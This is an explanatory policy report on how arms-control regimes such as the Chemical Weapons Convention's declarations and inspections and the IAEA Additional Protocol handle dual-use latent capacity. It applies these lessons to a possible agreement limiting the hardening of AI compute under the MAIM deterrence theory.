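# Declaration and inspection of dual-use capacity in arms control, and its use for limits on AI compute preparations

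## What is latent capacity, and why might AI compute need limits on it?

Arms control agreements restrict weapons, but states make weapons with equipment, materials and skills that also have peaceful uses. Several agreements therefore provide for monitoring lawful industry and technology without banning it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, states report on parts of their chemical industry and admit international inspectors. Under the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the same year, states tell the agency about much more than their nuclear material and give its staff access to more places. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, gained the right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Since 2025, some writers on AI policy have suggested that states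 may want an agreement about the chips and buildings that run advanced AI. Its negotiators would face the same difficulty, because nearly everything they wanted to regulate would be lawful and in daily commercial use.

### The basic terms

Something is dual-use if it has both a permitted application and a restricted one. A standard example is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and textile dyeing. It is also a direct precursor of sulfur mustard, a blister agent used in the First World War. A firm can lawfully make thiodiglycol for ink, but its country then has latent capacity, meaning lawful equipment, sites, stocks or skills that a state could turn to a restricted use within a known time. The term describes what a state could do, regardless of what it intends.

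Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for a bomb. The same kind of centrifuge can do both, and producing reactor-grade uranium takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Breakout time is how long a state would take to get a restricted capability after deciding to abandon a limit. A state can shorten it beforehand by building up a large stock of reactor-grade uranium or installing more centrifuges than its reactors need. These are preparatory steps, meaning lawful actions taken in advance that can often be explained innocently.

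Breakout time matters because the other parties must notice the change, agree on what it means and respond before that time runs out. Suppose that noticing takes two months and an effective response takes four. A breakout time of a year would leave them a margin, but if it were three months, even immediate detection would be too late because the response alone takes longer than that.

Most of what the parties know in advance comes from declarations, which are a state's formal reports to its treaty partners or an inspectorate about its sites, stocks and activities. Inspectors then check declared sites through routine inspections, which are visits made under a standing programme and not prompted by an accusation. They check for correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, and completeness, meaning that the state declared everything it should have. If a government reports that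 one plant made 40 tonnes of a precursor last year, inspectors can test the figure against the plant's ledgers, tanks and deliveries. If there is a second, unreported plant, the figure may still be correct, and inspecting the first plant more carefully will not reveal the second. To check completeness, inspectors need evidence from elsewhere, such as trade records, satellite images or a tip.

### Making capacity visible, and capping it

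States negotiating a treaty can treat lawful capacity in three ways. They can leave it unregulated, as in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but imposed no obligations on the factories that could make them. They can make it visible through declarations, inspections or overflights, without limiting how much anyone has. Or they can cap it by agreeing on a maximum number of machines, size of stock or state of readiness.

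The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Additional Protocol and the Open Skies Treaty mostly made capacity visible rather than capping it. A chemical company may produce as much thiodiglycol as it can sell for peaceful purposes, provided its government reports what the rules require. The Convention does cap some activity, holding each state to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protective work, but that activity is small compared with the industry that inspectors monitor. A limit on preparations to protect AI compute would be a cap, and treaties have rarely capped readiness itself.

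Inspectors have a different job under a cap than under a regime that aims for visibility. In a visibility regime, a large stock is not itself a violation, and inspectors check whether the declaration matches the site and whether anything is going to a forbidden use. Under a cap, the quantity can be the violation, so the parties need an agreed limit, an agreed way of measuring, and good grounds for thinking that nothing lies outside the count. An unreported site that might be only a clerical failure in a visibility regime may be the entire breach under a cap. Members also give up more under a cap, because each forgoes useful capacity that it could otherwise lawfully have. The long record of states accepting inspection is therefore weaker evidence that they would accept a cap.

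### The argument for keeping AI compute exposed

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, along with the buildings, power, cooling and networks they need. The idea that states might agree not to protect it too well comes from a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

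Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let the one state that had it dominate all others. If that state keeps control of the AI, its rivals face a state they cannot resist, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a threatened state would disable the project rather than wait for it to finish.

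*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Spies could find out what the project is doing. Insiders could tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and hackers could covertly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If covert methods were not enough, the state could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply and, at the extreme, fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Because every leading state could do this to every other, none could expect to complete a bid for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

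The standoff lasts only as long as the projects remain vulnerable to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that for now they are. They say nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, a later tenfold expansion would be close to impossible, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. These figures are rough, but they matter because construction time is a large part of breakout time.

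*Superintelligence Strategy* does not rely on the cost of fortification alone to keep data centres exposed to attack. It recommends "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications", partly because a mere rumour of fortification could frighten a rival. As a precedent, it cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences because they feared that strong defences would upset the balance between them. It also recommends inspections to help states tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, and cites Open Skies as a model of mutual observation.

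Fortification is one form of hardening, which means protecting AI compute against physical attack or sabotage. A state could also disperse its compute over so many sites that no single attack would disable it. A reader who defends the theory, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's leading critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought that a state wishing to escape the standoff would be drawn to both methods. The commenter also thought that states which valued the standoff might agree to keep their compute centralised and unhardened.

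An agreement of that kind would leave preparations unrestricted, a gap that the centrifuge plant illustrates. Two rivals could keep all their AI data centres above ground, as promised, while one of them excavated large caverns for some other stated purpose and bought far more cooling equipment than it needed. It would have broken no promise, but if the agreement collapsed, it could move its chips underground well before its rival could, and for a time it would be safe while the other remained exposed. A rival that saw this coming would have a motive to make the same preparations or to attack early. A limit on preparatory steps would be meant to remove that motive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose understandings about fortification only, so the limit on preparations extends their argument.

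A limit on protecting and dispersing data centres would be hard to write, because companies already protect them against thieves, terrorists and bad weather, and spread them out to be near customers and cheap power. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves urge states to guard model weights against theft by rogue actors. Some protection would have to stay lawful, and negotiators would have to decide how much.

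### Would mutual sabotage work?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the standoff would hold. They argue that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, the launch of a weapon, and on warning systems that detect it in time. AI has no such event because its capability grows in small increments, and a rival that tolerates each one may never find the moment to object. The rival cannot count on seeing the increments either, because developers might train models across many scattered sites or in concealed ones, and even an open project may reveal little about how dangerous its product is. The threat to attack may also lack credibility. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a Chinese leader who took that seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear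 war.

They also sketch an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, obscure their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a regime of sabotage threats without firm coordination. The sketch matters for any treaty because it presents hardening as an option a government might reasonably want to keep. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, argued that MAIM also depends on there being some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems.

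Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They concede that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers and that transparency and verification are the remedy. The red line they name is the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human researchers involved. They add that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying how severe, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. On escalation, they expect states to misread each other less if they spell out their responses in advance. They also think a state that hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate would reveal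 its hostile intentions.

The reply on red lines suits deterrence better than it suits a treaty, because a vague threat can frighten a rival but an inspector cannot verify compliance with a vague limit. The argument about hostile intentions has a similar weakness, since it assumes that outsiders can distinguish hardening from ordinary security. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that fully automated AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. That answer is less reassuring than it was in 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about summer 2025, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

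The two sides disagree about how practical hardening is, and the need for a limit depends on who is right. If burying a large data centre is as slow and expensive as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, compute will stay exposed for some years anyway, and an agreement would mostly reduce suspicion. If concealed or underground sites prove workable, as Wildeford and Delaney think possible, compute would stay exposed only if states agreed to keep it that way. The agreement would then matter much more, but inspectors would find it much harder to check.

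### Where politics stands in late 2026

AI companies and their staff have begun to call for a slower and verifiable pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to verify its commitments, with international coordination as a further step. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, still rejected a pause.

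As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the hardening or dispersal of AI compute, or preparations for either. The United States and China have set up a dialogue on "superintelligence" to exchange testing practices, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. President Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

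## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention watch plants it does not forbid?

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), bans chemical weapons without completely banning any chemical. Article II treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare.

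The exemption's second condition is that the types and quantities of a chemical must fit the permitted purpose. A dye maker that sells 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and keeps two tonnes in its tanks meets it easily. If the same firm built up 500 tonnes with no expected customers, the stock would probably fail the test and count as a weapon, whatever purpose the owner claimed.

The rule for equipment is looser. A building or reactor counts as a weapons production facility only if someone designed, constructed or used it after 1945 to make the most dangerous agents, to make other weapons chemicals with almost no peaceful use, or to fill munitions. A reactor that could make a nerve agent falls outside the definition if its owner bought it to make pesticides and uses it for that, and a state may own any number of such reactors.

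The purpose rule covers toxic chemicals even if they appear on none of the treaty's lists. In February 2026, five European governments said their investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted toxin from a South American frog. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, and chemists have synthesised it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. The Director-General replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. The treaty still allows laboratories to study epibatidine for pain relief.

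The purpose rule is hard to evade on paper, but inspectors can do little with it because they cannot measure intentions. The negotiators therefore added lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine which sites states must report and inspectors may visit. According to the annex that contains them, the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is.

### The three schedules and the fourth class

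Schedule 1 covers agents and precursors with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX, sulfur mustard and ricin. The one-tonne national cap applies to this list, and states enforce it at home. In Britain, anyone who wants to make, hold or use these chemicals needs a licence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that 11 organisations received one in 2025, two of them with permission to produce.

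Schedule 2 covers chemicals that weapons makers could use and that industry makes in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, the incapacitating agent BZ, and amiton, a highly toxic relative of VX. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in very large amounts, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Armies used both as weapons in the First World War, and manufacturers now use them to make plastics.

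The fourth class has no list of chemicals. It covers "other chemical production facilities", which synthesise large amounts of discrete organic chemicals outside the schedules. Discrete organic chemicals include almost all carbon compounds, except carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The threshold is lower for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because a plant that already handles these elements is likely to be closer to being a weapons plant. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard contains sulfur.

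For each class, the treaty sets a declaration threshold, the yearly quantity above which a state must declare a site. A site that exceeds a second, usually higher threshold is subject to routine inspection.

| Class of site | Declare above | Inspect above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
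| Schedule 2: precursors, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other facilities: all unscheduled organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other facilities: one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The thresholds apply to different activities. For Schedule 2, a state must declare a site that produced, processed or consumed the chemical in any of the previous three years, or that expects to do so in the next year. For Schedule 3, only production counts, either in the previous year or expected in the next. For the fourth class, only past production counts.

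Governments must declare sites that fall between the two thresholds, such as one that makes nine tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, and inspectors do not routinely visit them. The gap saves inspectors' time, but any government that wanted to avoid routine visits would also know how large each plant could be.

### What the forms ask

Each member state has a national authority that collects figures from companies and passes them to the OPCW in The Hague. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, which are legally required to answer it. The OPCW therefore receives each government's account of its industry, which can be complete only if the government has found all the relevant firms.

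The Schedule 2 form is the most detailed. A state gives the name, owner and address of the site and the building that houses each plant. It states whether the plant is dedicated to the declared chemical or multipurpose, and how much of the chemical the plant could make in a year. It also reports how much the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purposes. On the Schedule 3 form, a state leaves out production capacity and gives output only in broad ranges, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes. For the fourth class, a state does not have to name the chemicals and supplies little more than a list of sites with their addresses, main activities, approximate number of plants and a range for total output.

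Even the capacity figure for Schedule 2 covers only the declared chemical. The treaty defines production capacity as how much of a specific chemical a plant could make in a year, using its current or planned process. A plant that could make 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol but makes only 14 must report the 60, so the form does reveal spare capacity for that product. The form does not cover how much of some other chemical the same reactors could make after a few weeks of refitting, which is closer to the plant's latent capacity.

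States must also declare some activity before it happens. For Schedules 2 and 3, they must report planned production at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later additions to a site's plans at least five days before work starts. This duty is valuable because it makes an undeclared production run a violation even if the product is harmless. But five days is too short for other governments to do much, and the duty does not extend to the fourth class. It also does not cover new equipment as such, so a firm can install ten more reactors without advance notice to the OPCW if it has no plans to make scheduled chemicals in them.

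Each state also reports national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. These figures allow a rough check on completeness, because one state's reported exports of thiodiglycol to another should match the other's reported imports. Britain collects this information for any quantity, and 253 organisations contributed to its totals in 2025, compared with the ten that filed Schedule 1 or 2 site declarations. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, and trade figures cannot reveal a chemical that a state makes and uses at home.

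### One plant, from declaration to inspection

Suppose a firm has a single site with several buildings. In one building, it uses a set of corrosion-resistant reactors to make, in turn, dye ingredients, a flame retardant and thiodiglycol. The rest of the site makes 600 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule.

The firm plans to make thiodiglycol for the first time in 2027, producing 14 tonnes. That exceeds the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. Its government tells the OPCW by early November 2026 what the site will make and in which months, then reports by the end of March 2028 what the site actually made. The form describes the building as multipurpose, with a capacity of 60 tonnes a year, and lists the textile industry as the customer. The 600 tonnes also put the site on the list of other chemical production facilities.

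Inspectors must make their first visit within a year of that first declaration, and they choose the date so that the firm cannot predict it. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the site, and they may stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit. In particular, they check that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals outside the rules, that the declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use.

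Much of the inspection is bookkeeping. If a plant had no thiodiglycol in January and has since made 14 tonnes and delivered 11 to customers, three tonnes should remain. Inspectors may trace the pipes from the delivery area to the reactors and on to storage and waste treatment, and may look at the reactors from the outside. They also take samples to look for scheduled chemicals that the state has not declared. Sampling is harder to defeat than a check of the books, because a firm can rewrite a ledger in 48 hours more easily than it can remove every trace of a chemical from its pipes. If inspectors ask to see other buildings, the host must clarify the matter that concerns them but may negotiate the terms of entry.

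Suppose the firm stops making thiodiglycol after 2027. Because the rule covers the previous three years, the site remains a Schedule 2 site for a while. After that it belongs only to the fourth class, although it still has the same reactors. The government then gets five days' notice of an inspection, and the visit lasts at most a day. Inspectors may see records only if the host agrees that this would help, and sampling is optional. The firm's ability to make a chemical agent has hardly changed, but the monitoring is much weaker. Declarations and inspections under the Convention depend directly on the chemicals a site makes and only indirectly on its equipment.

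### The criterion of convertibility

The first visit to a Schedule 2 site is the one point at which inspectors assess what the equipment could do. They estimate how much risk the site poses so that the OPCW can decide how often to return and how closely to look. Part VII, paragraph 18 of the verification annex lists what they should consider: the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts in storage, the amounts of feedstock, the plant's capacity, and the "capability and convertibility for initiating production, storage and filling of toxic chemicals".

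This last criterion is close to the idea of breakout time. To apply it, inspectors have to ask what the firm would need to change before it could make an agent, store it safely and put it into munitions. They would presumably check whether the reactors resist corrosion, whether the ventilation could protect workers from something far more poisonous than dye, and whether the site has equipment for filling containers. The annex gives no scale or unit, such as weeks, for the answer.

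A site that scores high because a firm could convert it quickly may receive more visits, to a maximum of two a year, but its owner need not make it harder to convert. The Convention limits readiness directly only in special cases, such as former weapons plants that states have converted to civilian work and the small reactors of a state's single Schedule 1 facility. Paragraph 18 is therefore a partial precedent for a limit on preparations to protect AI compute. States have agreed that international inspectors may judge how ready a lawful commercial site is for forbidden work without accusing anyone, but they have not agreed on a limit to readiness for industry in general.

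### How often inspectors can come

For Schedule 3 sites and the fourth class, the OPCW draws sites at random by computer. The draw is weighted, so that visits spread fairly across regions and the characteristics of each site have some influence. The treaty also caps how many such visits a state can receive in a year. If a state has declared N sites in the two classes together, the maximum is

3 + 0.05 × N, or 20, whichever is lower.

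A state with 40 sites can receive 3 + 2 = 5 visits a year, which covers 12.5 per cent of its sites. For a state with 1,000 sites the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20 applies and coverage falls to 2 per cent. A state reaches the limit at 340 sites, and each additional site it declares after that makes a visit to any other site less likely.

If every site has an equal chance of inspection and the OPCW uses its full allowance, a site in the larger state has a 98 per cent chance of no visit in any one year. Its chance of no visit in ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. In the smaller state, the ten-year figure is about 26 per cent. If a forbidden programme were spread over ten of the larger state's thousand sites, inspectors would have about an 18 per cent chance each year of visiting at least one of them, and would then have a day to notice something wrong.

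These figures depend on their assumptions. The real draw is weighted, so a plant with suspicious features should be more likely to be picked than an ordinary one. The cap does not apply to Schedule 2 sites or to the challenge inspections described below. But it means that inspectors visit the smallest share of plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries, where a secret programme would be easiest to hide. The negotiators presumably accepted this because a proportional rule would have placed most of the burden on a few large states.

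### The record since 1997

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its background paper for a United Nations conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). States have continued to admit inspectors to lawful businesses through long periods of bad relations. The five inspections in Britain in 2025 ended with no unresolved issues.

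The OPCW used to inspect 241 industrial sites a year, but the number has fallen since the pandemic. In 2025 it inspected 200 sites in 39 countries: 11 in Schedule 1, 49 in Schedule 2, 10 in Schedule 3 and 130 in the fourth class. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. For 2026, it set aside 33.2 million euros of its 82.9 million euro budget for verification of every kind.

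Inspectors may not reach those numbers. In March 2026 the Director-General warned the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan unachievable. The 2027 figure was always provisional, and a new draft budget for that year came before the Council in October 2026, according to the catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

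Some states submit their declarations late. The deadline for declaring industrial activity in 2025 was 31 March 2026. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met it, six of which had nothing to declare. A year earlier, 76 had met the deadline. Of the 90 states that declared relevant activity for 2024, 21 were late. Some, including Belgium and Ireland, were late by only a day or two, but Turkmenistan declared in November 2025 and Kuwait in March 2026, almost a year late.

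Most of these delays are probably administrative. Belgium is unlikely to be hiding anything, and small ministries often file late. The delays still weaken the system as a source of warning, because when almost a quarter of reports are late for innocent reasons, other members can't infer anything about a state's intentions from a late report. A treaty that relied on declarations to give its members time to react would need much stricter filing. States appear to be more punctual in declaring planned activity. Only two were late with their 2026 plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites, each by a few days, though only 41 states had to file or chose to.

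### Is the fourth class inspected too thinly?

The fourth class received 130 of the 200 inspections in 2025, but it is so large that only a small share of its plants are inspected each year. From 2015 to 2019 Britain received an average of six such inspections a year, while about 87 organisations declared production of discrete organic chemicals. From 2020 to 2025 the average was just under three, for about 72 organisations. The yearly chance of a visit fell from roughly one in 15 to one in 25, partly because of the pandemic.

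The cap sometimes limits inspections even for an industry of this size. In 2024, 69 British organisations declared discrete organic chemicals and one declared Schedule 3 production. If each had a single site, the cap would have been 6.5 (3 + 3.5), which permits six visits. Britain received six that year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's yearly totals. In 2025 it received three.

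Governments disagreed about this class from the beginning. The treaty delayed inspections of it until the fourth year, allowed the member states to call them off, and required a review of the rules once there was some experience. Governments now argue mostly about the total number of inspections. In its statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged a return to 241 inspections a year and called this a restoration of past practice, not an increase. China said in a statement on the same budget that it still had concerns about the number of industry inspections, but supported adopting the draft by consensus.

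There is a reasonable case for inspecting the fourth class lightly, because most plants in it are poorly suited to making weapons. The class includes pesticide plants with flexible reactors, but also sites that make hundreds of thousands of tonnes of methanol in equipment that can make little else. Scheduled chemicals are by definition closer to weapons, and inspecting more fourth-class plants would leave inspectors less time for the sites that handle those chemicals.

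One argument for heavier coverage of plants like the pesticide plant is that the schedules list the agents and precursors negotiators knew about. A government that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have reason to choose an unlisted chemical and a plant that handles none of the listed ones. The argument is stronger if the concern is latent capacity, because much of that capacity lies in flexible equipment like this plant's. Visits also matter more at these plants because the declaration form reveals so little.

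Selecting sites better would probably help more than adding inspections of the current type. The OPCW may weight its selection by what it knows about each site, but for this class it knows only the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a range of output. If states also had to declare whether a plant was multipurpose and what its reactors were made of, inspectors could concentrate on the sites that could be converted. A treaty on AI compute should likewise require states to declare the features that make a site convertible, even if those features are lawful and the quantities are small.

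### Challenge inspections

Under the Convention, a member state that suspects an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection at any place in any other member state. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. This requires the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection therefore goes ahead if the Council is deadlocked or does not act, which is unusual in international bodies.

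The host state learns of the request, including the location, at least 12 hours before the team lands. It has up to 36 hours after the landing to bring the team to the site. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, they may negotiate for another 72 hours, so the host must provide access inside the boundary within 108 hours of the landing. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours. For sites declared under the schedules, the host must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours, but this shorter limit does not cover the fourth class.

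A state that uses every delay can keep inspectors out for 120 hours after the first notice, the same five days that a fourth-class site gets before a routine visit. But inspectors are watching for much of that time. The host must begin to record vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Once the team is at the boundary, it can film the exits, examine departing vehicles on negotiated terms and take samples of air and soil. People on foot and their private cars are exempt. A state could probably get documents or small samples out, but it would struggle to remove a reactor. If the host has covered or withheld sensitive items inside the site, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

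The OPCW reports that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection by late 2025, although its staff hold exercises to stay ready for one. The reasons are partly guesswork, since governments rarely explain requests they did not make, but the rules suggest several. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, because the suspicion was wrong or the host removed the evidence in time, the accused state can present the result as proof of its innocence. The Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and may make it pay some of the costs. The accuser must also expect a request in return, aimed at a site it would prefer to keep closed.

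States also use gentler procedures. A member can ask another for clarification, and the other must reply within ten days. Ukraine invited the OPCW to send technical teams, which found a riot control agent in samples from the battlefield. Chemical weapons have allegedly been used in Sudan's civil war, and the states concerned have been talking under the Council's supervision. The Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the OPCW's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative in such a situation, and that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request.

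The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred violations without anyone having to request one, but the record is not enough to confirm this, and Syria, which became a member in 2013, was evidently not deterred. Governments are likely to leave a tool unused if it requires them to accuse another government in public, because the accusation is politically damaging when relations are poor and they prefer to ask quietly when relations are good.

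### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in October 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of declared agents, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed. But inspectors were never able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete, and they documented repeated use of chemical weapons after Syria had joined, some of it by the Syrian armed forces.

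From 2014 onwards, inspectors reported gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, which they grouped into 26 outstanding issues. These involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may have failed to declare. The inspectors could tell fairly early that the declaration was doubtful, but by March 2026 only seven of the issues had been resolved and they still could not say what was missing.

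Progress came mainly from the fall of the Assad regime in December 2024, after which the new authorities gave inspectors access to sites, people and documents. The OPCW now believes that over 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Between March 2025 and March 2026, its staff visited 20 of them, interviewed experts from the programme and received 34 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages. Samples from one previously undeclared site contained indicators of nerve agents. In June 2026 the government amended the original declaration, adding facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open at the end of that month.

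Inspectors in Syria lost evidence because of a delay, even though the government was cooperating. In August 2025, former weapons experts told them about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but inspectors could not visit until conditions were safe. When they arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the team saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. The authorities have promised an investigation.

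Syria is an extreme case involving secret weapons rather than ordinary factories, and inspectors gave it far more attention than they could give to a commercial plant missing from a list of several hundred. This makes the comparison less reassuring for a limit on AI preparations. Syria's omissions also left chemical traces, and witnesses eventually became willing to talk. A cavern excavated for some other stated purpose, or a warehouse of spare cooling equipment, would leave no forbidden substance to sample.

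## What does the IAEA Additional Protocol reveal about nuclear capability?

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of an incomplete declaration more than 20 years before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must place all its nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. The standard safeguards agreement dates from 1971 and works much like the bookkeeping at a Schedule 2 chemical plant. The state reports its stocks of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure them at agreed points inside declared facilities. The negotiators focused on material because they thought getting it was the main obstacle to building a bomb.

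### Iraq's hidden programme

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than the standard agreement allowed. They found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods and to design a weapon. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, reports that before the war inspectors had regularly visited two reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre. They had no routine right to enter the other buildings there, where Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing enrichment equipment.

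Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but other parts of the programme broke no reporting rule. Iraq produced more than 100 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate at home, and the agreement did not require it to report material at such an early stage of processing. Its factories made magnet parts and centrifuge components, which contain no uranium and so fell outside the agreement. It was also building several large plants in secret. The rules of the time required a state to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could nearly finish a plant it never meant to declare without breaking them. Each of these preparations shortened Iraq's breakout time.

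In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, changed the rule on new plants. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. This may be the most useful change of the period for a treaty on readiness, because construction often takes longer than any other step and the IAEA now gets notice at the start of it.

The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection at an undeclared location, but its staff had come to see such requests as confrontational and would make one only with a compelling case. Governments now see challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in much the same way. The IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, after plutonium samples contradicted the country's declaration and American satellite images showed two disguised structures that looked like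 waste stores. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

IAEA staff thought they could take some new steps under the existing agreements, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium at places they already visited. They wanted a new legal instrument for the other steps, because a state could withdraw voluntary permission at any time. They looked at the Chemical Weapons Convention for ideas. A committee of member states negotiated the model text of the Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. Each state decides whether to conclude a protocol, but if a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement concludes one, it must accept every measure in the model.

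### What Article 2 requires states to declare

Article 2 of the model text lists the declarations a state must make. The state sends its first set within 180 days of the protocol taking effect and updates most of it by 15 May each year, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). The declarations cover uranium mines, nuclear waste and small stocks that the older agreement exempted, along with five subjects that relate to latent capacity.

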